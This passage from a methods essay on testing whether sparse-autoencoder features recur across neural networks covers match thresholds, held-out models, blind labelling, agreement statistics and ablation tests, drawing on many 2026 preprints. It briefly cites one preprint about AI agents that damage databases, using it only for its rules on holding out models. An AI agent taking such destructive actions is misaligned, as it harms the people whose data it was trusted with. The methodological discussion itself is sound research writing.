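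Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the rule. They trained SAEs of many sizes on the outputs of two text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) and asked whether features of small SAEs reappear in larger ones. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 72.6% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE for one embedding model had a match in each of five larger SAEs. With activation correlation instead of cosine, also at 0.7, the figure was 59.7%. They also repeated the analysis at other thresholds and with a stricter pairing rule that drops any feature with more than one candidate partner. The stricter rule hardly changed the result when they compared SAEs trained on different data, with 26–59% of features matching under the ordinary rule and 25–57% under the strict one.

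The null used principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and at most 15% of them matched across data sets. This is a more demanding null than random directions, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because there were only 3,072 or 4,096 components against 16,384 SAE features, and principal components have to be at right angles to each other. All these comparisons are between SAEs for the same model, so they set an upper limit on how much matching to expect across models.

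A sweep over thresholds guards against relying on a result that holds at 0.70 but disappears at 0.72. It only works as a test if the team decides beforehand which range to sweep and how much of that range the result must hold over, because otherwise they can choose thresholds that favor their claim after seeing the results.

A team can also derive the cut-off from the data, as Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) did in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained crosscoders on pairs of models, one from before and one from after preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. For each feature, they computed the later model's share of the total decoder length. A share near one half suggests that both models use the feature. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to these shares and used it to classify features as belonging to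 the earlier model, the later model, or both.

Fitting a mixture adapts the cut-offs to the scale of the data, but it sets them using the same features they are then used to classify. A mixture of three curves will produce three groups even if the shares form one smooth hump. If a team refits the mixture for every pair of models, "shared" may also mean something different each time, which would make it harder to compare how much different training methods preserve. Fitting the mixture on a few calibration models and then freezing the cut-offs would avoid both problems.

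The same approach works for the invented legal-language feature. Suppose the team compares pairs of untrained networks and finds that 99% of features share fewer than 15 top passages with their best match. With random SAEs on trained networks, 99% share fewer than 19. As a positive control, the team trains another SAE on the source model from different starting weights, and nine in ten features share at least 30 passages with their counterpart. A threshold of 25 would then reject nearly all chance matches and accept most true ones. If features in the positive control had typically shared only 22 passages, the same threshold would reject most true matches, and failing to find the feature in a new model would be very weak evidence that it was absent. The team could also set the threshold at the lowest score at which matched features still have the same effect when the team changes them.

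### McCann's four bars

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, went further than most interpretability researchers in setting pass marks before the analysis. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single independent researcher. It mainly studies a transformer with 104,448 weights that reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and reports each bracket's type, its nesting depth, and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann set four "bars" for claiming to understand such a model, then applied them to models trained from other seeds.

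| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | Seed 0 | Seeds 1–4 against seed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Output probabilities, by KL divergence (zero if they are identical) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017, a near miss | 0.00002 to 0.00019, three of four pass |
| Parametric | Weights, by squared difference after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0, passes by construction | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of clamping a component to its average, by correlation | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, passes by construction | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
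| Predictive | Predicted and measured loss after removing a component, by correlation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, passes by construction | The same numbers as the causal bar |

McCann had planned to compare the trained model with a specification compiled from a program. Instead, the specification became a tidied version of seed 0's trained weights, so the parametric bar passes by comparing seed 0 with itself. McCann had also planned to predict each component's effect by attribution patching, a quick estimate from the gradient at a single point. Across five seeds, the correlations between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the path from a component's average activation to its actual one. By a mathematical identity, this sum equals the effect that the experiment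 measures, apart from rounding, so the causal and predictive bars pass too. McCann says that these passes only check the testing machinery.

The behavioural threshold was the only one seed 0 could have failed, and seed 0 failed it. McCann reports this as a near miss and doesn't move the threshold, which is how a pre-specified criterion should work. The paper is less consistent about changes to the earlier plan. It calls a switch in the penalty on weights the project's "one deviation", but it also describes a new predictor, a new kind of specification, and a test with a tenth of the planned samples.

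The comparisons between seeds are more informative because every bar could fail there. Only three of the bars are distinct, since McCann measured both the causal and predictive bars by comparing the effects of ten components. The seeds were also not fully independent, because seeds 1–4 used seed 0's trained input and output weights. Even so, models that behaved almost identically had very different weights, and the effect of removing a component in one model poorly predicted its effect in another.

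But the parametric bar may be too strict to be useful. As a check, McCann built a decoy by copying seed 0 and averaging some of its output weights, which ruined the copy's ability to report depth. The decoy's parametric score was 0.36, while the four working models scored between 0.49 and 0.58 before McCann improved the alignment method and between 0.26 and 0.30 afterwards. Under the original method, the decoy looked closer to seed 0 than the working models did, so no threshold would have passed them and rejected the decoy.

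### Matching directions and failed reconstruction

McCann next trained an SAE on each model and compared their features. At the later layers of the bracket model, at least 98% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.89. McCann repeated the comparison on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 512 units per layer. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features matched, with average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, but the share that matched fell to 62% at the last layer.

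By this measure, the models are nearly identical. But when McCann fed one model's activations into another model's SAE, the reconstruction at every internal layer of the bracket model was worse than guessing the average activation. On Pythia, the explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the output of the third layer onward.

McCann then aligned the two models' activations by choosing the rotation *R* that minimises ‖*A*ₙ*R* − *A*₀‖, where *A*₀ and *A*ₙ are their activations on the same tokens. After the rotation, the original SAE reached an EV of 0.98 to 0.99 on the bracket model and 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia. McCann concludes that separately trained models learn the same features but express them in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

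The large recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. McCann also fed the bracket model's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE reconstructed it with an EV of 0.94 to 0.98. This noise contains no features, so nearly all of the recovered score could come from lining up the main directions of variation. Part of the recovery may not need a rotation, because McCann fitted the rotation to activations with their averages subtracted, and a difference in averages could account for some of the original failure. The paper gives no noise baseline for Pythia, where it matters more.

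On Pythia, the rotations' average distance from no rotation at all was 31.99, and the prediction for a random rotation is 32.00. If even a tenth of the 512 directions had stayed in place, the distance would have been about 30.4. This is good evidence that the models' coordinates are unrelated, but it doesn't help decide whether the models learned the same features, because a rotation fitted between two models with different features would probably look random too.

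Comparing the activity of single features is a more direct test. McCann ran the same SAE on both models and correlated each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. After rotation, the average correlation on Pythia rose from almost zero (0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer) to between 0.25 and 0.44, and the share of features that correlated above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. McCann describes what remains unexplained as small, but if a match required a correlation above 0.5, about half of the features would fail at the best layer and 85% at the worst.

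McCann's steering experiments add less than the abstract suggests. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann computed each vector in one model, as the difference between average activations on two kinds of input, and applied it unchanged to others. In the bracket models, a vector for nesting depth worked equally well in models trained from other random seeds, which McCann attributes to their shared output weights. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other models, and a vector for closing brackets had a much larger effect in them than in its own. On Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers all changed the output of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the source model.

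McCann calls this last pattern "inverted" transfer and describes it as a reversal of sign. But the measure for Pythia is KL divergence, which shows how much the output changed, not in which direction. A vector that corresponds to no feature in the target model might change the output just as much. McCann also says in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the paper reports tests only of unrotated vectors, which transfer badly.

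### Could the SAEs have started from the same weights?

The matching directions are hard to reconcile with the random rotation. If one model's coordinates are a random rotation of another's, a shared feature should point in unrelated directions in the two models. The best match among 4,096 decoder directions on Pythia should then have a cosine of about 0.18, the value expected for random directions, but McCann found 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders align while the encoders don't, but a decoder has to rebuild activations in the same rotated space that its encoder reads from. Something other than the models' features probably made the decoders similar.

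A likely candidate is the SAEs' starting weights. SAE decoders usually begin as random directions, as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and researchers often fix the random seed so others can repeat their work. SAEs of the same size, trained on different models with the same code, can then start with identical dictionaries. McCann's paper doesn't state how the SAEs' weights were initialized and reports no control with different starting weights.

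A shared starting point could explain the matches only if the decoders stayed close to it. Korznikov and colleagues found that, in one SAE, most decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 or more with their starting point after 10% of training. By then the explained variance had reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting point and otherwise drift in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is above McCann's cut-off of 0.5. For that cosine to reach 0.91 to 0.93, each direction would need a cosine of about 0.96 with the starting point.

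A dictionary that has barely moved from its random initialization can still reconstruct activations well, because the encoder can combine eight times as many random directions as there are dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted decoders reached an explained variance of 0.79. An encoder adapted to one model could then fail on another even though the two decoders look alike, which is the pattern McCann found.

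The explanation remains unproven. Korznikov and colleagues published these cosines only for the first tenth of training, and they used a different type of SAE with 73,728 features. Paulo and Belrose's results partly support the explanation but don't settle it. They found many orphans between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, where matching should be easier than across models. But they also found more shared features in smaller models and smaller SAEs, and Pythia-70m is very small.

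A team could run the missing control by training the Pythia SAEs again with different starting weights for each model. McCann estimates that training them takes about three hours on an ordinary graphics card. The team could also record how far each decoder direction moves from its start. If the starting weights produced the matches, the average best cosine should fall from above 0.9 to near the floor, which the team should measure with directions that follow the activations' covariance. If it stays above 0.9, the models' directions do agree, and the random rotation result needs another explanation.

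## Held-out models and blind labelling

A team that calibrates a threshold on a few models sees how those models behave and will tend to write a rule that suits them. In the legal-language example, the threshold of 25 shared passages suited the calibration models, but the team can only learn whether that threshold works in general by testing it on models they haven't looked at. Similarly, the people who label features shouldn't know the expected answer.

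### Freezing the claim before opening the test models

A held-out model is one that the team doesn't use to form its claim or tune its criteria. The team first explores its development models freely, trying out scores and fixing bugs. It then freezes everything that could affect the verdict: the code, the SAE settings, the threshold, the list of held-out models and the rule for handling failed runs. It runs the procedure on the held-out models only after this freeze, and it reads the results once, after every run has finished.

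*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a preprint about AI agents that damage databases, gives unusually complete rules for holding out models. Khurdi used four models for development, held out three, and named a replacement in advance in case one proved unusable. The rules forbade using a held-out model to debug even a single test case. If Khurdi had to fix the code after a held-out model had run, that model no longer counted as held out, and the test had to restart on a model that had not yet been used.

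That last rule matters because researchers look for bugs selectively. If a feature fails to appear in a held-out model, the team will check whether the SAE trained properly and may find a real fault, but they would not have checked if the feature had appeared.

Khurdi also set a minimum amount of data. The development models had suggested that a single test run misses a damaging combination of model and task 80% of the time. To confirm this, the held-out models had to produce at least eight such combinations. They produced five, with a miss rate of 57.5%, and Khurdi reports the result as underpowered, not as a confirmation. Khurdi did not follow some other rules, however. The plan said to rerun any group of runs with more than 20% errors, but Khurdi kept three groups that exceeded the limit.

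A team must also be able to show when it froze its plan. For the preprint *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), the researchers froze their protocol on their own machines and published hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The preprint acknowledges that the hashes prove the files haven't changed, but not when the freeze took place. A public registry or an independent timestamp would prove the date. The researchers also made 44 dated amendments before the final freeze, many of them prompted by development results. Such changes are harmless if nobody has opened the test data yet, but readers have to trust that the data were unopened at the time.

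If a model doesn't exist when the team freezes its plan, nobody can have inspected it, which avoids much of this difficulty. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a preprint on which rules language models keep during training, the researchers chose three replication seeds before training any model from them. They then trained the models and left them unexamined, reserving them for a later set of registered predictions.

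Testing a claim on new seeds shows only whether it holds for one architecture and training recipe. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how a rule can fail on other models. Its method for finding circuits starts from a measure on which about 18% of attention heads stood out in three small Pythia models. Among models with about a billion parameters, the share was 25.8% for Pythia, 4.7% for OLMo and 27.3% for OLMoE. Testing only more small Pythia models would not have revealed these differences, which led the authors to narrow their claim to models of one family and scale.

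Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, applied the full design to nine transformer language models from seven families to study how small changes to a model's weights combine. They registered their properties and thresholds, developed the tests on six models and ran them once on the other three. One registered property was that the effects of two updates on a model's activations would add up. At full strength, this held in only one of the three held-out models.

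One of their registered tests could not fail. It was meant to check whether the gradients from a mixture of tasks span at most 32 directions, but they planned to run it on only 32 gradients, which can never span more than 32. When they later used up to 256 gradients, the number of directions showed no sign of levelling off. Registration and held-out models don't prevent this kind of mistake, but a team can catch it by running the frozen procedure on artificial data for which the claim is false, before opening any test model.

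### Three hundred recurrent networks

Bugaud tested a mechanism on far more networks in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. First, researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism and register the rule for making it, and only then generate the test data and apply the rule blind to held-out models. Second, they change the mechanism and compare the effects with those of controls. Third, they check whether the claim still holds under new conditions without retuning.

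Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks. An Elman network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(*W* *h*ₜ + *u*ₓ)

Here *W* is a matrix of weights and *u*ₓ depends on the symbol just read. The mechanism consists of input-invariant dimensions, parts of the hidden state that stay the same whatever symbol comes next. A network could use one as a memory, for example by switching it on at the first "b" in a sequence and keeping it on until the end.

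On 300 fresh networks, the blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time. At the cut-off Bugaud had registered, 97.8% of the networks the rule flagged were true positives, and it found 92.0% of all positives.

Bugaud started with 15 candidate hypotheses, and 13 failed their registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the thresholds were strict enough to reject something. Testing that many hypotheses also makes it more likely that some pass by luck. If each test wrongly passed one false hypothesis in 20, at least one of 15 false hypotheses would pass 54% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 networks, but it would be a serious worry in a study that tried 15 hypotheses on five models.

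The study provides very little evidence about language models. Researchers can train hundreds of Elman networks for far less than the cost of one large language model. The mechanism also has an exact mathematical definition, while identifying a legal-language feature depends on an SAE's dictionary and a person's description of what the feature responds to.

Related work suggests that similar results may not even extend to other recurrent networks. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* describes a certificate, computed from a network's weights, that the network will answer correctly on much longer sequences than it saw in training. The certificate worked well for simple recurrent networks that were large enough, but for only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs, which use gates to control what the network remembers.

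In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud shows that certificates of this kind require a task in which some state is permanent once reached. Checking whether a *b* has appeared yet meets this requirement, but checking whether the number of *b*s is even does not. The method succeeded in all 350 cases on tasks with a permanent state and in at most 7% of cases on tasks without one. Predicting the next word of a legal document involves no single permanent state.

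### How many models a test needs

Suppose a share *p* of all models in a population would pass the test. If a team draws *n* of them at random, the probability that all *n* pass is *p*ⁿ. If all *n* do pass, the team can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this happen less than 5% of the time. The lowest value it can't rule out is

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% lower bound on the share of models that would pass.

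| Held-out models, all of which pass | 95% lower bound on the share that would pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.99 |

A feature found in all five of five held-out models could still be missing from almost half of all models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found failures using three held-out models, but three passes would have confirmed little.

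The bound drops quickly as models fail the test, from 0.86 when all 20 pass to 0.78 when 19 pass and 0.60 when 16 pass. The strong version of the legal-language claim required at least 16 matches in 20 models. A team with exactly 16 matches could say that the feature probably occurs in most models in the population, but not that it occurs in 80% of them.

The team also has to decide in advance whether to report a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. Khurdi uses two-sided 95% intervals, so zero damaging runs out of eight leaves a damage rate of up to 36.9% possible. The one-sided limit for the same data would be 31.2%. Either is valid, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the data will be tempted to pick the more flattering one.

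All these figures assume that the models are independent draws from the population, and related models are not. Five models from one developer may share training data, code and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so if one has the feature the others probably do too. For *n* models in families of *m*, with a correlation ρ between the results of models in the same family, the effective number of models is

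*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, count as 20/3, or about 7, independent models. If all 20 pass, the lower bound is then roughly 0.64 instead of 0.86. This bound is approximate because the formula for the effective number comes from the variance of an average. Adding more models from the same four families helps less and less, since the effective number can never exceed 4/0.5 = 8. Eight models from eight separate families would provide at least as much information as any number of models from these four.

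Whether two models count as related depends on the claim. The language models in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a preprint on what experiments can establish about how a network computes, include the original GPT-2 small and five retrained versions of it. The five retrained models are close to independent samples for a claim about GPT-2 small trained from new seeds. But all six models come from one family, so they may provide little more evidence than one model would for a claim about language models in general.

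The correlation ρ is hard to estimate from a small study. Khurdi estimated how much results clustered within 13 combinations of model and task and got a slightly negative value, which is impossible for a real clustering effect of this kind. Khurdi set the estimate to zero and warned that this showed only a failure to detect clustering. A team with four families is in a similar position, so it should fix a cautious value of ρ before the test instead of estimating one from the results.

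Testing many features doesn't make up for testing too few models. If a team finds matches for 990 of 1,000 features in one new model, it has a precise estimate for that model but has still tested only one model.

Because models are expensive to train, a team may want to train them one at a time and stop when the answer is clear. This would invalidate the guarantees of the ordinary formulas, because every extra look at the data is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops an alternative for experiments that intervene on a model, where researchers often monitor the evaluation as it runs or steer it towards suspected failures. The method is "anytime-valid", meaning its guarantees hold whenever the researcher decides to stop. The same statistical idea could apply to a sequence of held-out models. A team could then stop early, usually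 with a looser bound, but still couldn't change the match threshold after seeing the first few models.

### Hiding which features should match

Even with fresh models, somebody has to judge whether two features respond to the same property. Leavitt and Morcos compare interpreting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. In the invented example, the labeller who knew which features belonged together gave them all one label, while the labeller who didn't know gave them several. Blind labelling means describing or comparing features without knowing which model, match or control they come from.

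For the legal-language feature and 20 held-out models, a full procedure could run as follows:

1. **Choose the passages.** The match score counts shared passages, so a rater who sees both lists of top passages can work out the score by looking for duplicates. The team should therefore show each feature's strongest passages from new text, using a different half of that text for each feature in a pair. It should also print plain text without marking the tokens, because token boundaries can reveal the model.
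2. **Mix in controls.** The 20 candidate pairs go into a file with ten unmatched pairs and ten null pairs. The unmatched pairs should be difficult, such as the legal feature next to one for business news. The null pairs contain features from SAEs with frozen random directions, which can look surprisingly meaningful.
3. **Remove the clues.** Each pair gets a random code, and the file contains no model names, match scores or control labels.
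4. **Fix the scale.** Raters choose "same property", "related but different", "unrelated" or "no clear property", with written examples of each. The team decides beforehand that only "same property" supports a match.
5. **Test the raters.** Each rater first has to judge a few practice pairs with known answers.
6. **Rate separately.** Three raters work alone, and the team locks their answers before anyone opens the key.

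Researchers in other fields already use most of these steps. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) asked psychiatrists to rate transcripts from two AI systems. The psychiatrists didn't know the hypothesis, which system had produced each transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs, and none of them rated both members of a pair. The study also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years. A universality study could similarly exclude raters who have argued publicly for one side.

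Removing information from the raters' file is safer than asking them to ignore it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of interventions on a language model, an outside annotator worked from a form that omitted the name of the experimental condition and the result of an automatic filter. Raters can also be tested. In *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a preprint about AI agents with personas, evaluators had to find deliberate errors in ten control pairs before their ratings could count.

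The plan also has to cover how disagreements between labellers will be resolved. For *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two volunteers scored 180 shuffled responses from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written each one or how strongly the researchers had steered it. Their scores differed by at least three points on 17 responses, which went to an adjudicator. The adjudicator was also blind, but was one of the study's authors and so knew what the researchers hoped to find. Someone outside the study would be a better choice.

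### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they give the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rater's answers were randomly shuffled among the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

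The two human annotators in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* agreed on 84% of cases when they chose between two labels, which gave a kappa of 0.68. The same 84% can be worth much less. Suppose two raters judge 100 candidate pairs, and each says "same" for 90 of them. Both say "same" for 82 pairs, both say "different" for two, and they split on the other 16. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

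κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

The raters agree that most pairs match, but they hardly agree on which pairs don't. Some researchers consider kappa too harsh here, because its value becomes unstable when one answer dominates. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1. With two possible answers, AC1 replaces kappa's chance agreement, *p*ₑ, with 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "same" answers. For the invented raters, AC1 is 0.80.

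These two figures give very different impressions on their own, so the team should name its statistic in advance. It can also avoid most of the problem by including enough unmatched and null pairs to make "same" the right answer about half the time. The two statistics are then nearly equal, as in the medical study, where both were 0.94.

For a scale with ordered steps, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses one to compare people's scores with automated scores. With three raters, a team can report kappa for each pair. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this in a study of features in an image generator. The researchers changed selected features, and three annotators compared the images from before and after. The annotators chose from a fixed set of answers and never learned which features had changed. They labelled 1,524 items,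 with kappas between 0.71 and 0.80. For 53 items they gave three different answers, and the researchers used the first annotator's label, though counting those items as failures would have been more cautious.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a mistake. For example, if all three raters call every passage with the word "shall" legal language, they will agree perfectly and be wrong about a feature for commands. The control pairs show whether this is happening. A team could require raters to call no more than two of the 20 controls "same property" before it uses their verdict on the candidates.

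### People and language models as raters

Language models now label most SAE features, because no group of people could read the top passages for millions of them. A language-model judge is also easy to blind, since it receives only the text in its prompt.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a blinded judge to check a classifier that identifies "semantic" SAE features, whose associated tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The classifier uses three formulas, which measure how alike the tokens are in spelling, how alike they are in the model's representation, and how strongly the feature concentrates on a few tokens. Liu and Deng gave the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, five tokens per feature and asked whether these expressed one coherent meaning, without showing it the classifier's label. Across three models and about 96,000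 features, the average kappa between judge and classifier was 0.83.

This figure is less impressive than it looks. Liu and Deng gave the judge only features that passed all three formulas or failed all three, leaving out the ones in between, which a judge would find hardest. They also compared the judge with a formula and not with people, so the result doesn't show whether a person would agree with either. The judge assessed each feature alone, but a team testing universality needs a judge that can tell whether two features from different models mean the same thing, which is harder.

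*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context* compares a judge with a blind human annotator on 100 responses from language models. They agreed in 97 cases on whether the response mentioned a misleading cue. In the other three, the judge found a mention and the annotator did not. Three cases may be a coincidence, but a real bias in that direction would inflate a count of matches even with a very high kappa, so a team should also report the direction of disagreements.

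*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports one round of annotation by two people and another by a person and a language model. With two labels, kappa was 0.68 for the two people and 0.76 for the mixed pair. With five labels, it was 0.54 for the people and 0.42 for the mixed pair. The language model therefore did about as well on the simple question and perhaps worse on the finer one. The comparison is only suggestive because the study was small, with 25 cases in its control condition.

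Judges also make characteristic errors. The preprint *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) searched several language models for SAE features that make the model write with a particular emotion. A single judge often marked a near-synonym as a different emotion, such as "dread" for "horror", so the researchers switched to a majority vote among five language models. When they steered with random features as controls, they also found that judges tend to call incoherent text "confused". Without this finding, they would have catalogued any feature that only made the model's writing incoherent as a feature for confusion. They now run two random-feature controls in every check.

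A panel of five language models won't correct an error that all five make, and models trained on similar text probably share many errors. For a universality study, a reasonable compromise would be to have the panel rate every pair and three people rate a random sample of perhaps 100, with more from the pairs on which the panel disagreed. If the people and the panel disagreed more often than a limit set in advance, the study would use the people's ratings.

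### How much difference does blinding make?

Particle physicists sometimes add a secret number to a measured value and subtract it only after settling on an analysis. This shows that blinding can work in a field that relies on complicated calculations, but not how much bias it would remove from feature labels. The best evidence from interpretability is about controls rather than blinding. The random features in *Compositional Literary Primitives* exposed a kind of false label that the authors say they would otherwise have accepted. In one *DifFRACT* experiment, blind annotators judged the image unchanged every time the researchers had altered only control features.

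None of these studies had the same raters label the same features with and without the identifying information, so none measures the effect of blinding. Two non-exhaustive literature searches found no universality study that used blind labelling.

The missing experiment would be easy to run with a language-model judge. A team could show the judge the same 40 pairs twice, once blind and once with the model names and match scores, and count how many verdicts changed. The team could also attach false match scores to some of the control pairs. If the judge labelled more unrelated features "the same" when given a high score, the increase would measure how much the score alone can sway a label. Human judges would remember the pairs, so the team would have to randomly assign each person to a blind or an informed group.

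## Causal tests of a matched feature

Two features can pass the match threshold and look alike to blind raters but still affect their models' outputs differently, because a feature's effect depends on the later layers. One model might use its legal-language feature to predict words such as "shall", while the matched feature in another model barely affects the next word.

A match score may also cover only part of a feature. Decoder cosine, for example, ignores the encoder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) shuffled the encoders within copies of several SAEs and left the decoders unchanged. Each feature then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original, but none of the 640 sampled pairs had the same effect on the network.

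A causal test measures the work directly. It changes a model's internal activity and checks the effect against a stated prediction.

### From an effect in the source to a prediction in the target

Researchers mostly use two interventions. Ablation removes a feature. On each token, an SAE feature contributes its coefficient *z* times its decoder direction *d*, so the team subtracts that contribution from the activations *h* and runs the remaining layers on the result:

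*h* → *h* − *zd*

Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength α, often on text where the feature is silent:

*h* → *h* + α*d*

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the feature, while steering tests whether activity along the feature's direction is enough to produce that behaviour, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

For the invented legal-language feature, a test could run as follows:

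1. **Measure the effect in the source model.** Ablating the feature raises the prediction loss by 0.10 on legal text and by 0.01 on other text, a difference of 0.09. Similar features in the source model produce much smaller differences. If they didn't, there would be no specific effect to look for elsewhere, and the test would stop here.
2. **Predict the effect in the target model.** The team records that ablating the matched feature will produce a difference between 0.045 and 0.135, which is within half of the source effect.
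3. **Intervene in the target model,** using passages that played no part in the matching or in step 1.
4. **Compare with matched controls.** The team ablates 100 other features from the target's SAE that are active about as often and as strongly, but on other subjects. The matched feature has to produce a larger difference than at least 95 of them.

The team has to decide four things before step 3, the first of which is how strong the intervention should be. Li chose ablation because it has no strength to tune. Steering has a strength, α, and the same α can be a large change in one model and a small one in another. For example, one of McCann's vectors needed about four times the strength outside its own model. One solution is to set α in each model to the feature's average coefficient when it is active.

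The second is the outcome measure. The models' coordinates differ, so it has to be something that both models produce, such as loss on the same passages. It should show the direction of the change as well as its size. The third is the set of controls, which are needed because ablating almost any active feature does some damage. The fourth is the tolerated difference. Without one, people can count any effect in the right direction as a success or any discrepancy as a failure, depending on what they already believe.

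### One encoder, several dictionaries

Li's preprint comes closest to a frozen test of this kind, although it compares SAEs and not separately trained models. Li worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into a list of vectors. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs on one layer from different seeds and paired their features by decoder cosine. Li then ablated a feature and, separately, its partner. If δ is the change that the first ablation makes to the encoder's output and δ′ the change that the second makes, the error is

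ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A partner whose removal does nothing scores 1. A partner with an effect in the same direction but half the size scores exactly 0.25, and one with an effect of the same size has to point within about 29 degrees of the original.

In a development setting (layer 11 of DINOv2, with 6,144 features per SAE), 1,038 of 2,560 pairs passed (40.5%). Li used these pairs to fit a rule that takes less compute. It predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li froze the rule, the bound of 0.25, two kinds of control and three planned comparisons before testing three new settings.

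| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs the cosine rule got wrong | Random-decoder controls that passed, of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 57 | 0 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 66 | 0 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 86 | 0 |

The first planned comparison required matched pairs to pass clearly more often than controls, and they did in every setting. This requirement was fairly easy to meet. A control with an unrelated effect scores about 1 or more, so controls could have passed often only if most ablations changed the output in much the same way.

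The second comparison tested whether the output test is worth running. Li required the test's verdicts on one half of the images to agree with its verdicts on the other half clearly more often than the cosine rule agreed with them. One setting met this requirement by a single pair in 2,560, and none met it on fresh images. The third comparison, on whether passing features keep the same name, could not go ahead because the image labels provided names for fewer than one feature in ten.

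A strict, fitted cosine rule was therefore nearly as good as the causal test here, but a looser threshold would have done much worse. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the causal test. Even the fitted rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed.

After seeing these results, Li tried a third method, which compares what the two features add at the layer without running the later layers. It was wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs per setting and took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. In one mistake that persisted on an independent set of images, the two features added nearly the same vectors (an error of 0.178), but the later layers turned these into clearly different outputs (an error of 0.451).

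Few of the failures occurred because the second SAE had split a feature into several. Li checked this by replacing the partner with the best weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, which raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the half-width setting.

Since the encoder never changed, these pass rates are a rough upper limit for the same procedure across models. At layer 6, 88% of pairs failed even though both SAEs described the same network. A 10% pass rate between two models at such a layer would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the models differ. A team should first run its causal test between two SAEs for the source model, as a positive control.

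### Does a feature do what its label suggests?

Researchers often name a feature after the text that activates it most. The preprint *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined how often such a name predicts an effect. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This enrichment test rejected all 16 null cases, which included random directions and scrambled features.

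They then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. Of these 600, 405 had enough examples in fresh text and a suitable control. The researchers ablated each feature and computed

*S* = (Δ*L*₁ − Δ*L*₂) / SE,

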